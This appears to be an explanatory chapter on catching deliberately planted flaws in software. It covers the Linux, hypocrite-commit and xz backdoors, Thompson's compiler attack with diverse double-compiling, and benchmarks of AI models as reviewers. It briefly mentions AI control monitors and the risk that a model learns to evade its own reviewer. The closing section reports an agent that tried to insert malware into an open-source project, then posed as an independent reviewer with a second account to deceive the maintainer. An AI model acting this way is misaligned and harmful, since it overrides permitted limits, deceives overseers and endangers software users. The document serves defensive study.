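A comparison of this kind exposed a real attack on Linux. Freedom to Tinker's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* (2013) explains that the developers kept the master copy of the source code in a system called BitKeeper. Every change carried a short explanation with a pointer to the record of its approval. Some developers disliked BitKeeper, so the project also kept a duplicate in another system, CVS.

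On 5 November 2003, Larry McVoy, a developer of BitKeeper, noticed a change in the CVS copy that had no such pointer. According to the same essay, nobody had approved the change, and it was not in the master copy. Somebody had apparently broken into the CVS server and inserted it. Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Back-Door Hack Attempt Discovered* (2003) reports that the CVS records falsely listed David Miller, a long-standing Linux developer, as the author. The real author is still unknown.

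The change added two lines to `wait4`, a function that a program calls when it needs to wait for something to happen:

```
if ((options == (__WCLONE|__WALL)) && (current->uid = 0))
        retval = -EINVAL;
```

The lines let any program take over the machine by calling `wait4` with a certain combination of two options. They look like a check that returns an error if a program run by user 0 asks for those options. User 0 is the administrator, known as root, who can do anything on the machine. But the second condition has a single equals sign, so it makes the current user root instead of checking who the user is. The assignment's value is 0, which counts as false in C, so the error line never runs and the call continues as usual.

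McVoy's tools for copying the code to CVS flagged the change. A developer who replied to one of his messages that day credited the extra checks he had built into the export. Information Age's *Attack on Linux kernel foiled* reports that these checks caught the change within 24 hours. The checks compared records and did not require anyone to understand the code.

When another developer then asked what the changed lines were, McVoy (2003), in *Re: BK2CVS problem*, posted them to the kernel mailing list with the two versions of the file labelled "GOOD" and "BAD". Twenty-five minutes later, a reader, Chad Kitching, suggested that they looked like an attempt at a backdoor. McVoy agreed and added, "Good eyes, I missed that" (quoted in Ladd, 2003, *Re: BK2CVS problem*). He already knew that the change was unauthorised, but had still overlooked the single equals sign.

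Others on the list had far less to read than a normal reviewer does. They saw only two lines, which were already under suspicion and came without the innocent explanation that would accompany a real patch. In *Thwarted Linux backdoor*, Jones cites the attempt as an example of what examiners of voting software must be able to catch. It is a good example of a subtle flaw, but it gives little evidence of whether an examiner would catch one.

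The attacker also chose a poor place for the change. CNCF's *Linux Kernel CVS Repository Hack* rates the impact as low because the CVS copy was only a mirror and developers did not normally submit changes there. An attacker who used the ordinary approval process would have left no mismatch between the two copies, but would have had to convince a reviewer.

### Hypocrite commits

In 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested Linux's ordinary review process. They sent maintainers, the developers who accept or reject changes, a few patches that appeared to fix minor bugs but were meant to introduce serious ones. They called such patches "hypocrite commits".

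They looked for code that needed only one more step to become dangerous. One example is a use-after-free, in which a program frees a block of memory and later uses it as if it still held the same data. If the later use is already in the code, the patch only has to add the line that frees the memory. In a function that handles errors, such a line looks like proper cleanup. The reviewer sees a short, plausible fix, and the code that makes it harmful may be in another function or file.

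Wu and Lu sent the patches under false names. They said they told the maintainers about the flaws before anyone could merge the patches, and that no flawed patch from the experiment entered the kernel. Their university's ethics board had decided the work was not research on human subjects. Many kernel developers disagreed, since the maintainers had not consented to an experiment that used their time and tested their judgement. In April 2021, after further faulty patches arrived from the same research group, the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman stopped accepting contributions from the university. Wu and Lu apologised and withdrew their paper, which the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy had already accepted.

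The experiment provides only limited evidence of how well reviewers detect planted flaws. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board reported in May 2021 that the maintainers had caught or ignored all the invalid patches. A maintainer who ignores a patch keeps the flaw out but has not detected it, and a persistent attacker could send the patch again. A handful of patches is also too few to estimate a detection rate. Kernel developers then re-examined the university's earlier contributions, which its researchers had sent in good faith. Most were sound, but some contained mistakes that the original reviewers had missed. An adversary's flaw that resembles an honest mistake could have passed review in the same way.

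### The xz backdoor

Whoever attacked XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems, put most of the malicious code where reviewers don't read. Using the name Jia Tan, they contributed useful work for more than two years and became one of the project's maintainers. In February and March 2024, they released two versions with a backdoor.

The backdoor had two main parts. One was compiled malicious code, hidden in compressed files that supposedly served to test the software. A compression project has good reason to keep such files, some of them deliberately corrupt, and nobody can review them by reading. The other was a script that extracted the code and built it into the compression library. Jia Tan put the altered script only in the release archives, which Linux distributors download to build the software, and not in the public repository, where other developers follow changes.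 On some systems, the program that handles remote logins loads this library indirectly, and there the backdoor let the holder of a secret key run commands without logging in.

Andres Freund, a developer of the PostgreSQL database, discovered the backdoor while measuring the performance of his own software. He noticed that failed remote logins were using a surprising amount of processor time and taking about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He also remembered unexplained errors that a memory-checking tool had reported weeks earlier. He traced both to the compression library, examined how the distributors built it, and published his findings on 29 March 2024, before the backdoored versions had reached most stable releases of Linux.

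One part of the attack was visible in the public repository. Jia Tan had changed a test that decides whether to switch on a security feature called a sandbox, which restricts what the software can do. The test tries to compile a few lines of code, and the change added a stray full stop that prevented them from compiling, so the sandbox stayed off. Nobody reported the full stop for about a month, until Freund's message led people to search the project's recent changes.

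Comparing the release archive with the repository would have revealed the altered script. But release archives often contain automatically generated files that the repository lacks, so a difference alone was not suspicious. Reproducible builds, in which independent parties compile the same source and compare the results, would not have helped if everyone had started from the same archive.

Of the two real attacks, the one in 2003 was first noticed through a missing approval record and the one in 2024 through a half-second delay. Once people had a reason to suspect two particular lines in the first case and one library in the second, they could work out what the attacker had done by reading the code. Two cases cannot show how often reading fails, particularly since we only know of attacks that somebody noticed. Both clues also came from avoidable mistakes. Using the normal approval process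 in 2003, or writing a faster backdoor in 2024, would have removed them.

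## Checks by machine, from reformatting to comparing compilers

A tool applies the same rule to every line of a program, however innocent the surrounding comments look. If a trick depends on a particular construct, a checker can ban the construct or have a tool flag every use of it, rather than rely on a reviewer to notice it. Wheeler lists 15 such countermeasures in his survey of the underhanded code contests. He tried five of them on the Obfuscated V entries, the programs that miscount votes.

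### Rules that remove hiding places

The simplest rules deal with layout. Michael Moore's Obfuscated V entry closes a comment early, continues with live code laid out like more comment, and adds a second closing mark where a reader expects the comment to end. In Kristian Nielsen's entry, a loop seems only to skip spaces because the `if` statement below it has the same indentation, but the loop actually repeats that statement. A reformatting tool exposes both tricks by laying code out according to its real structure, provided the author of the code doesn't control the tool. Reformatters can have bugs, so Wheeler suggests compiling the program before and after reformatting to confirm that its meaning hasn't changed. Syntax colouring gives the same information less reliably. Wheeler didn't notice the difference in colour when he opened the Python program with the misleading slashes in his own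 editor.

Compiler warnings target common mistakes. GCC, a widely used C compiler, can warn about an assignment used as a condition, as when someone writes `=` for `==`. A programmer who wants the assignment can turn the warning off with an extra pair of parentheses, which also alerts reviewers. This warning catches two Obfuscated V entries. It would not have caught the line somebody planted in Linux in 2003, because the assignment there already had the extra parentheses. Another GCC warning flags shadowing and exposes the trick in Zalewski's winning entry.

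Macros need stricter rules, because the compiler pastes in their text without regard to what surrounds it. Fredrick Oehrstroem's entry defines a test for votes that go to none of the three candidates:

```
#define OTHER(v) !BUSH(v) && !KERRY(v) && !NADER(v)
```

Further down, the program contains the condition `!OTHER(input)`, which a reader takes to mean that the vote is for one of the three. After the compiler pastes in the text, the new exclamation mark applies only to the first term:

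```
!!BUSH(input) && !KERRY(input) && !NADER(input)
```

The two exclamation marks cancel out, so only a vote for Bush meets the condition. Wheeler's rules allow a macro only where nothing else works, and they require parentheses around the whole expression, which would have prevented this. They also require capital letters in macro names, so that a macro can't redefine a keyword, as Chris Ruppert's entry does with `break`. A separate ban on the letters l and O as names prevents entries from passing them off as digits.

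Other checks run the program. AddressSanitizer monitors every use of memory and stops the program if it reads or writes where it shouldn't, but this slows the program to about half its normal speed. Paul Parkanzky's entry, one of the two contest winners, writes the date in words into a space that has room for "first" and "third" but not for "second". On 2 November the text overflows and skews the count. AddressSanitizer can catch this only if the tester runs the program with that date. GCC can warn, without running the program, that the space is too small.

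Measuring test coverage, the share of the code that the tests have run, can help a tester find such a trigger. One of Wheeler's contest entries has a separate, faulty counting routine for election day. If no test sets the clock to that date, a coverage report lists the routine's lines as never run. A coverage report would not flag the change that students in the Hack-a-Vote exercise made to how the program compares names, because the altered lines run in any ordinary election.

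Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. A miscounted vote doesn't crash anything, so the checker adds assertions, which stop the program if a condition that should always be true is false. An assertion that the price is never negative would probably have exposed the extra-holiday flaw from the review trial within a few attempts, since a fuzzer that generates whole numbers at random produces a negative one about half the time. This works because the rule is easy to state and the trigger is common. Many fuzzers can also find rarer triggers piece by piece, by keeping any input that reaches new code and varying it further. An adversary can prevent this by having the program compare a number computed from the whole input with a stored value, as one Hack-a-Vote pair did with candidates' names, because a nearly correct guess then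 reaches no more new code than a bad one.

Wheeler recommends fuzzing with assertions and cites the organisers of the failed Rust contest, but he did not measure how well the method works against planted flaws.

### Five countermeasures against 40 programs

Wheeler had to know which lines caused the flaw in each Obfuscated V entry before he could judge whether a tool had found it. The contest's own explanations misled him in four cases, including the entry with the misused remainder operator. Another explanation, for Brad Grzesiak's entry, mentions "gets", a C function that the program never calls, when the flaw is a single equals sign. Travis Fisher put his attack in the compile command, which the organiser lost and replaced with one that turns C's test for a space into a test for the letter K. The explanation of Geir Thomassen's entry describes a macro that isn't in the published code.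 That program appears to count correctly, so Wheeler left it out, leaving 40 samples.

| Countermeasure | Trick it targets | Samples caught | Caught by no other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCC with many warnings on | Common mistakes, shadowed names | 15 | 7 |
| Strict limits on macros | Pasted text that changes meaning | 9 | 5 |
| Ban on l and O as names | Letters that look like digits | 8 | 6 |
| AddressSanitizer | Reading or writing outside allotted memory | 5 | 2 |
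| Reformatting and syntax colouring | Code disguised as a comment | 2 | 1 |

Together the five countermeasures catch 30 of the 40 programs. GCC should also have caught Nielsen's misleading indentation, but a compiler bug, which Wheeler reported, prevented it. Wheeler judged that six of the other nine programs would look suspicious to a human reviewer, for example because the code repeats itself or uses a strange script to compile itself. One of the remaining three, by Jared Sohn, compares each vote with a small "n" twice, instead of with a small "n" and a capital "N", so Nader loses the votes marked with a capital. The contest had scored these three at 5.3, 4.3 and 3.7 out of 10. The countermeasures catch both winners, so the programs that fool people best are evidently not the ones that tools are most likely to miss.

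The 75% figure is generous. Wheeler ran only GCC on every sample, and the other results are largely his judgement of what would happen. He also chose the five countermeasures after studying the samples. He acknowledges this and says he wanted only to show that simple measures can often work. A fair estimate would require testing the countermeasures on new samples.

The study doesn't measure false alarms either. GCC also reported many mistakes unrelated to the planted flaws, such as the wrong format for printing a number. Wheeler rightly did not count these as catches, but a reviewer who doesn't know which flaws were planted would have to investigate them. Wheeler cites Les Hatton, who applied the 2004 edition of MISRA C, a set of coding rules for critical systems, to real code and found the ratio of real problems to false alarms unacceptably low.

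A more serious limit is that the contestants wrote for human judges in 2004 and had no reason to avoid these checks. Static analysis tools, which examine code without running it, are mostly public. Wheeler (2009) points out in his doctoral dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, that an adversary can keep running them and revising the malicious code until they no longer flag it. Tool makers also tend to give up on errors that are hard to diagnose, so an adversary can choose a common mistake, which is easy to pass off as an accident, and make it too complicated for the tool to detect.

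Åkesson's warhead code would probably have passed all five countermeasures. His cosine function stays inside its array, so AddressSanitizer wouldn't flag it, and GCC's ordinary warnings can't reveal a conflict between separately compiled files. Wheeler suggests that checkers keep some of their tools private, so that a generator can't test its work against them.

### When the screen and the compiler disagree

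In 2021, Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson of Cambridge University described Trojan Source, an attack that makes a program look different on the screen from what the compiler reads. Unicode, the usual standard for encoding text, includes invisible characters that control display order, so that a file can mix English with right-to-left languages such as Arabic and Hebrew. These characters change the order on the screen, but the compiler still reads the text in the order the file stores it. According to *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), most compilers accept these invisible characters in comments and in strings (quoted text).

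A short Python function that should add two numbers shows how the attack works. The file contains the following, where `[RLI]` stands for an invisible character that makes the rest of the line run from right to left:

```
'''Add num1 and num2, and [RLI]''' ;return
return num1 + num2
```

An editor may display it like this:

```
'''Add num1 and num2, and return; '''
return num1 + num2
```

The triple quotation marks enclose a description that has no effect on the result. The first `return` appears on screen to be part of that description, but in the file the description ends before it, so Python runs the `return` and exits the function before adding anything. Any test would expose this example, but an adversary could use the same method to disable a check that matters only when someone attacks the program.

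*What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) groups reordering with three related tricks. An adversary can insert invisible characters, hide text with backspace characters, or replace a letter with a lookalike from another alphabet. The last trick allows two functions to have different names that look identical.

These tricks are hard for people to see, but a tool can easily find them by searching for certain characters. The Rust compiler started rejecting the reordering characters by default, and its developers found no existing packages that used the attack. GCC added a warning, the code-hosting site GitHub added a notice, and the editor Visual Studio Code started showing the characters. Wheeler's list of countermeasures, published the year before, already included a rule allowing only basic English characters in source files, which would have stopped both the reordering and the lookalike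 letters. That rule is a nuisance for programmers who write comments in other languages. His milder version allows other characters inside comments, which would leave room for the attack unless the checker also banned the reordering characters.

The same risk arises wherever someone approves text on a screen. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* describes an operator supervising an AI coding tool who approves an administrator command different from the one displayed.

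### Thompson's compiler

A compiler translates source code into the executable that a computer runs, and someone who reviews the source assumes that the two do the same thing. Even a compiler that nobody has tampered with can break this assumption. Wheeler describes a Linux vulnerability in which the source used a memory address and then checked whether the address was valid. The C standard let the compiler assume that a program would never use an invalid address, so the compiler removed the check as unnecessary. A reviewer would have seen a check that the running program didn't have. Linux developers now use compiler options that reduce such risks.

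A malicious compiler can do far more. Paul Karger and Roger Schell described the danger in 1974, when they evaluated the security of an operating system called Multics. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, made it famous in his 1984 Turing Award lecture. The attack exploits the fact that many compilers are programs in the very language they compile, so people use the existing version of a compiler to compile the next one. Wheeler recounts what Thompson did with the Unix C compiler:

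1. Thompson added code to the compiler's source that recognises the Unix login program. When the compiler translates that program, it inserts a backdoor that gives Thompson administrator access.
2. He added more code that recognises the compiler's own source. When the compiler translates itself, it inserts both additions into the new executable.
3. He compiled this altered source with the ordinary compiler, which produced a corrupted executable.
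4. He removed both additions from the source, so that it was clean again, and kept the corrupted executable in use.
5. From then on, anyone who compiled the clean source used the corrupted executable to do it, and it put both additions back.

A reviewer could now read every line of the source code for the compiler and the login program without finding anything wrong, and recompiling both would not help. Thompson also altered the disassembler, a tool for inspecting executables, to hide the extra code. He tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it, and later said that the compiler had not left the company. Such attacks have also occurred outside demonstrations. In 2009, researchers discovered Induc, a virus that altered compilers for the Delphi language so that they infected every program they compiled.

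Ordinary tests are unlikely to find Thompson's backdoor, because the compiler misbehaves only when it compiles the login program or itself. Compiler developers often use a stronger test, in which they have a compiler compile itself repeatedly and check that the output stops changing. A corrupted compiler can pass this test too, since it reproduces its corruption each time. The backdoor disappears if developers change the login program or the compiler so much that the hidden code no longer recognises it. An attacker can reduce this risk by planting several triggers that each detect a different feature of the code.

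### Diverse double-compiling

Comparing a suspect executable directly with the output of a second, independent compiler doesn't work, because two untampered compilers normally produce different instructions from the same source, and by Rice's theorem no algorithm can always determine whether two executables behave alike. Henry Spencer suggested a method that avoids this problem in a short online post in 1998. Wheeler named it diverse double-compiling, proved that it works under stated assumptions, and tested it.

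Let A be the suspect compiler's executable and S its supposed source. Suppose the supplier claims to have produced A by having the compiler translate itself. The checker also needs a different compiler, T.

1. The checker compiles S with T and obtains an executable, stage 1.
2. The checker compiles S again, this time with stage 1, and obtains stage 2.
3. The checker compares stage 2 with A, bit for bit.

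Stage 1 will probably look nothing like A, because T translates source code differently. But stage 1 should behave as S specifies, and so should A if it is clean. Wheeler compares this to a program that prints the result of 2 + 2. The executables that two compilers make from it will differ, but both will print 4. Here the program is a compiler and its output is an executable, so a clean A should be identical to stage 2. If A contains Thompson's additions, stage 2 lacks them and the two differ. If the supplier built A with an older version of the compiler, the checker compiles that version's source in the first step and S in the second.

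A match shows that A does exactly what S specifies. The proof assumes that T translates the source correctly in the first step and that the compiler this source describes can correctly translate S. The computer and the comparison tool must also be trustworthy. T may be slow, buggy, or even malicious towards other programs, as long as none of this affects the result here. People still have to review the source for flaws, but they no longer have to examine the executable.

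A mismatch proves much less than a match. An honest compiler is certain to match only under further assumptions, chiefly that it is deterministic (it always produces the same output from the same input). The checker also has to know exactly how the supplier built A. If the results differ, at least one assumption is false, but the cause may well be innocent.

Wheeler found several innocent causes of mismatches in his trials. In the first trial, he tested a small C compiler, tcc, with GCC as the trusted compiler, and the executables did not match. One reason was a bug that made tcc choose longer instructions than necessary. The other was that tcc stored certain 10-byte numbers in 12 bytes without setting the last two, so those two could contain anything. Once he had worked around both problems, the executables were identical.

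He then used GCC as the suspect compiler and an Intel compiler as the trusted one. The results again didn't match, this time because GCC's build process copied part of an earlier result instead of recompiling it. After he corrected that process, every bit matched, which shows that the method can handle a large, widely used compiler.

Wheeler also tested two versions of a small Lisp compiler, a clean one and one that its author had deliberately corrupted using Thompson's method. Only the clean version matched. The differences in the other showed that it was looking for a login program, which a compiler doesn't need to do.

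An attacker could defeat the method by corrupting T so that it makes exactly the same changes as A. But the attacker doesn't usually know which compiler the checker will choose, and the checker can repeat the test with others or write a simple one in secret. To avoid detection, the attacker would have to corrupt all of them in the same way. Repeating the test therefore helps the checker, whereas repeated attempts usually favour the generator.

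An attacker might also have the operating system give the checker a clean copy of A while running a corrupted one. The checker can read the executable from the disk on another machine, or treat the operating system as part of the compiler and test both together, which requires much more source code. The attacker could also put the malicious code into the source of a single release and remove it from the next, after it has begun to reproduce itself. The safest defence is to repeat the test on every release before anyone uses it as a compiler.

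### Reproducible builds

Diverse double-compiling works only if the checker can recreate an executable exactly, and in 2009 this was often impossible. Aaron Hatcher, who worked with Wheeler, tried to recreate the GCC executable that came with Fedora Linux. He failed even with help from Red Hat, the company behind Fedora, because nobody had recorded all the details of how it was built, so Wheeler had to build his own copy of GCC for the trial. Even with good records, an executable can depend on when it was compiled, the name of the folder, random numbers, or the order in which parallel tasks finish.

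A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source, tools and instructions obtains the same executable, bit for bit. Developers of Debian, another version of Linux, began a large effort to make its builds reproducible in about 2013, and other projects joined them. Much of the work is removing sources of variation, such as the current time, which many build tools can now replace with a fixed date. By 2023, more than nine in ten Debian packages were reproducible in the project's own tests. Those tests compile a package twice and compare the results, which shows that others could recreate the package. To show that the copy people download matches its source, someone independent has to rebuild that version and compare the two.

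Comparing independent builds of the same source can catch an attacker who breaks into the supplier's build server and adds code there, because nobody else would get the same result. It can't catch a flaw in the source or, as with xz, in a shared release archive. It also can't catch Thompson's attack if everyone uses the same corrupted compiler, since they would all produce the same corrupted executable. Diverse double-compiling combines exact reproduction with a second compiler that the attacker has probably not corrupted.

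Another approach is to stop relying on an existing compiler. In 2023, the developers of GNU Guix, a system for building and installing software, announced that they could build their compilers through a long chain of steps starting from a 357-byte program, which is small enough for a person to check by hand. The process still needs an existing operating system and a much larger ready-made program to run the steps, so an attacker could try to hide a flaw in either of those.

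## AI models as reviewers of code with planted flaws

Compilers and other checking tools apply fixed rules, so they can't judge whether a change suits its stated purpose. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, can try to judge this. It can also read every submission a project receives, which few projects could pay people to do.

### Suspicion scores and false alarms

The checker gives the model instructions and the code to review. In the simplest setup, the model sees only the lines that a change adds and removes, perhaps with the author's description of the change. In a more elaborate setup, it can also open other files and run the program. The model replies with comments on particular lines or with a suspicion score, for example from 0 to 100.

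The checker then sets a threshold and has a person review every submission that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more flawed submissions but also flags more honest ones. The right threshold depends on how rare flawed submissions are. Suppose 1 submission in 10,000 has a planted flaw, and the model flags 80% of the flawed submissions and 1% of the honest ones. Out of a million submissions, the model flags 80 of the 100 flawed ones and 9,999 honest ones. Only about 0.8% of the flagged submissions are flawed, so a person has to review about 126 of them to find each planted flaw.

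The table compares this threshold with a lower and a higher one, for which the rates are invented.

| Threshold | Flawed submissions flagged | Honest submissions flagged | Alarms per million | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 95% | 10% | 100,085 | 0.1% |
| As above | 80% | 1% | 10,079 | 0.8% |
| Higher | 50% | 0.01% | 150 | 33% |

When flaws are this rare, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. If the model in the middle row caught every flawed submission, the share of alarms that are real would rise only to 1%. Cutting its false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise that share to 7.4%. At the higher threshold, alarms are credible, but half the flaws go undetected.

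### The critic study of 2024

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, is an early comparison of model and human reviewers. The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors recorded each bug, so the researchers knew what a reviewer should find. The researchers also asked them to check that a model reviewer, or critic, missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. They didn't strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler.

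The study compared human reviewers with ChatGPT, which was instructed to look for errors, and CriticGPT, a model from the same GPT-4 family with extra training in writing critiques that people rate highly. The human reviewers were contractors with a median of five years' self-reported Python experience. They could run the code and consult manuals, and they typically spent about 50 minutes on each answer. Other contractors, who didn't know who or what had written each critique, then judged whether it mentioned the inserted bug.

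Both models caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the human contractors did. The researchers also trained a separate model to recognise altered code. In the 10% of cases where that model was most confidently wrong, critics still caught about 54% of the bugs. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' weaker results mainly to their shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge of, for example, particular Python libraries. The researchers expect some people could outperform the models.

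One of CriticGPT's reviews shows both its strengths and its weaknesses. ChatGPT was asked to write a function that opens files only inside the folder `/safedir`. Its answer checked whether the file's path begins with `/safedir`, and CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name, such as `/safedir-old`, would also pass. But CriticGPT also objected that the function opens files only for reading, although the task didn't require anything else.

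The models raised trivial objections and reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did, though CriticGPT did so less often than ChatGPT. Contractors who edited a CriticGPT draft caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

McAleese and colleagues could also adjust how much CriticGPT complained. They generated 28 candidate critiques of each answer and chose the one with the highest value of

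r + λn

where r is a predicted quality rating and n is the number of passages the critique objects to. A larger λ favours longer critiques, which find more real bugs and contain more invented ones. Raising λ therefore has much the same effect as lowering a threshold on a suspicion score.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a first human rater had called flawless. When people rechecked the answers in which it reported a problem, they agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Second raters who saw such answers without a critique substantially lowered the rating in only 6% of cases. The critic was clearly useful, but about three quarters of the problems it reported led to no substantial change.

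The main comparisons used short programs known to contain bugs, so they don't show how often the critics would flag clean code. In another experiment, an early critic did not significantly help contractors pick the correct one of two solutions to a difficult contest problem.

### Reviewing whole projects

CriticGPT received a question and a short answer, but a patch to a real project may depend on code in many other files. OpenAI later trained a reviewer that can explore the whole project and run code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that this access helped a model catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms.

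They deliberately accepted somewhat fewer detections in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that interrupts them too often. Their aim is to report findings whose expected benefit exceeds their expected cost. Let p be the probability that a finding is correct, S what a correct finding saves, V the cost of checking it, and F the damage done by a false alarm. The expected value of reporting it is

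pS − V − (1 − p)F

which is positive when p is greater than (V + F)/(S + F). Suppose V and F are each worth an hour of a programmer's time. If catching an ordinary bug saves ten hours, the reviewer should report anything at least 18% likely to be correct. If a backdoor would cost 10,000 hours to clean up, a probability of 0.02% is enough. On the same assumptions, it pays to investigate alarms of which only 0.8% are real if each planted flaw would cost more than about 250 hours. A reviewer tuned to avoid annoying honest programmers will therefore stay silent too often for a checker who expects sabotage.

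By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside the company. It commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding system. The author altered the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people. OpenAI reported these figures about its own product, and they concern ordinary bugs rather than planted ones. A comment that led to no change may still have been correct, and the figures don't show how many bugs the reviewer missed.

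The same underlying model writes and reviews Codex's code, so Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that it is learning to avoid its own checks, although they cannot measure this directly. So far, the reviewer seems similarly effective on code by people and by Codex. But when they limited how much computation it could use, its ability to find known bugs declined faster on Codex's code than on people's.

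### Attacks planted in source code

Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *PRWeaver*, tested model reviewers on 208 attacks planted in ten real software projects, nearly all written in Python. The attacks broke rules such as those governing who may see certain data or how money moves through the program. An AI agent wrote each attack and an exploit to demonstrate it. The researchers kept an attack only if the exploit failed on the original program and worked on the altered one, and the altered program still passed the project's relevant tests.

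The study tested six combinations of tool and model, using three review tools that included Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot. They detected 50–60% of the attacks when reviewing one proposed change at a time, but only 16–22% when reviewing a long series of malicious and harmless changes together. Giving a model more of the project's history is evidently not enough alone, and a checker will probably catch more attacks by having the model review changes one at a time.

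These percentages fall within the range that human reviewers achieved on undisguised flaws, but the code was different, so the comparison doesn't show whether people or models are better reviewers. Without a false-alarm rate, the percentages also can't establish that a reviewer is good. They could well be lower against a determined adversary, since only eight of the 208 attacks used earlier feedback from a reviewer.

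AI control is the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they may be working against their users. In some experiments in this field, including some by the AI company Anthropic, a weaker but trusted model rates how suspicious a stronger model's work looks. The ratings have generally proved helpful but not reliable enough to be the only safeguard.

### Backdoors in compiled programs

A checker often receives only an executable, which lacks most of the names and structure that make source code readable. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026), in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, inserted backdoors by hand into several open-source network programs, such as a web server. They gave the executables to AI agents, along with tools that partly reconstruct source code from machine instructions. In most tasks, an agent had to both detect the backdoor and say where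 it was.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 49% of the tasks. On clean executables, the models reported problems that didn't exist 28% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro described a backdoor that supposedly ran any command a user typed as the value of an option, but the source code shows that the program reads that value as a number. Grabowski and colleagues think a practical tool would need a false-alarm rate below 0.001%, because most software is safe.

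The benchmark's results page, Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, lists two later results that show the trade-off between detection and false alarms. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview found 49% of the backdoors and raised false alarms on 17% of clean files. GPT-5.2-Codex, set to reason for longer, found 46% and raised no false alarms. Subtracting the false alarm rate from the detection rate gives 32 percentage points for Gemini and 46 for GPT-5.2-Codex, so GPT-5.2-Codex is the better checker by this measure, although it found slightly fewer backdoors.

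That perfect record on clean files comes from a small sample. The benchmark has 33 tasks, and only some use clean files. Even zero false alarms on 33 different clean files would be consistent with a true false-alarm rate of almost 9%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.001% would require about 300,000 clean files with no false alarms.

The researchers also did little to disguise the backdoors, and they believe a skilled person could have spotted them relatively easily. The web server's backdoor ran any command that arrived in an undocumented part of a web request. Claude Opus 4.5 found it within five minutes. A search for suspicious words turned up nothing, so the model listed the system functions each component uses and found one that runs commands. It traced the call to a function for a "debug header", reconstructed that function's code, and confirmed that the main program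 used it.

Claude Opus 4.6 missed a similar backdoor in dnsmasq, a program that assigns addresses to devices on a network. The seven-line backdoor ran commands sent by a device. The model found the exact function and the instruction that starts a command. But dnsmasq also runs scripts for legitimate reasons, and the model treated this as one of those cases without checking where the command came from. One of the human reviewers in the checklist trial made a similar mistake with MD5.

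Scores on this benchmark have risen quickly, from 21% for a model released in March 2025 to 49% for one released in February 2026. Models released since then may do considerably better. An adversary can also use these models, so Grabowski and colleagues recommend private models for defence. Wheeler makes the same recommendation for checking tools in general.

### Research code that doesn't match the paper

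A flaw in scientific software may leave the program working but make it compute something other than what the paper describes. Reviewers have an advantage here because the paper serves as a specification. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collects 635 mismatches between papers and their code. GPT-5 planted 543 of them on request. The other 92 were real mismatches that users or researchers trying to reproduce the work had reported. In one, the code squeezes two quantities into the range from 0 to 1, a step the paper doesn't mention.

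Baumgärtner and Gurevych gave 22 models a paper with its code and asked them to list mismatches between the two. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of the real ones, or 43 of 92. The best models made few false reports, so their main weakness was overlooking mismatches. Models had particular trouble with long inputs, papers outside their training data, and steps the paper omits.

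Finding a mismatch was much harder than confirming one. When the researchers built the collection, they had Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 check a report of each real mismatch, and they settled disagreements by hand. Gemini 3.1 Pro had helped to verify these mismatches, but it found fewer than half of them without the reports.

Nobody designed the real mismatches to deceive a reviewer, and someone had already noticed each one, so deliberate sabotage of research code would probably be harder to find.

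### Why skill at finding accidental vulnerabilities isn't enough

Recent models are strong at finding accidental vulnerabilities, but finding planted flaws is harder in two respects. First, a model looking for accidental vulnerabilities succeeds if it finds any of them, so it can skip the parts of a program it finds difficult. A checker looking for a planted flaw has to find the one the adversary chose. Second, a working exploit usually proves that an accidental vulnerability is real, but a planted flaw may break an unwritten rule, for example by letting employees buy a negative number of holidays. In that case, the checker has to work out the rule before testing anything.

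False alarms are a problem in both searches. In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, Dolan-Gavitt (2025) says they persist even when models can run commands to confirm what they find. He works for XBOW, a company that builds such agents. Grabowski and colleagues mention that the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for bug reports partly because so many AI-written ones were nonsense.

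### An agent that argued with its reviewers

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, disclosed that an agent in one of its tests had tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and was taking part in a hacking exercise with internet access and its safeguards deliberately switched off. It acted on the false assumption that infecting the project would help it reach its target.

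The agent proposed a change that contained code to install malware. Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, warned the project's maintainer. The agent then edited the change, urged the maintainer to accept it, and used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer and vouch for it. Demir didn't know he was arguing with an AI system and began to doubt his conclusion. He ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help analyse it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer rejected the change.

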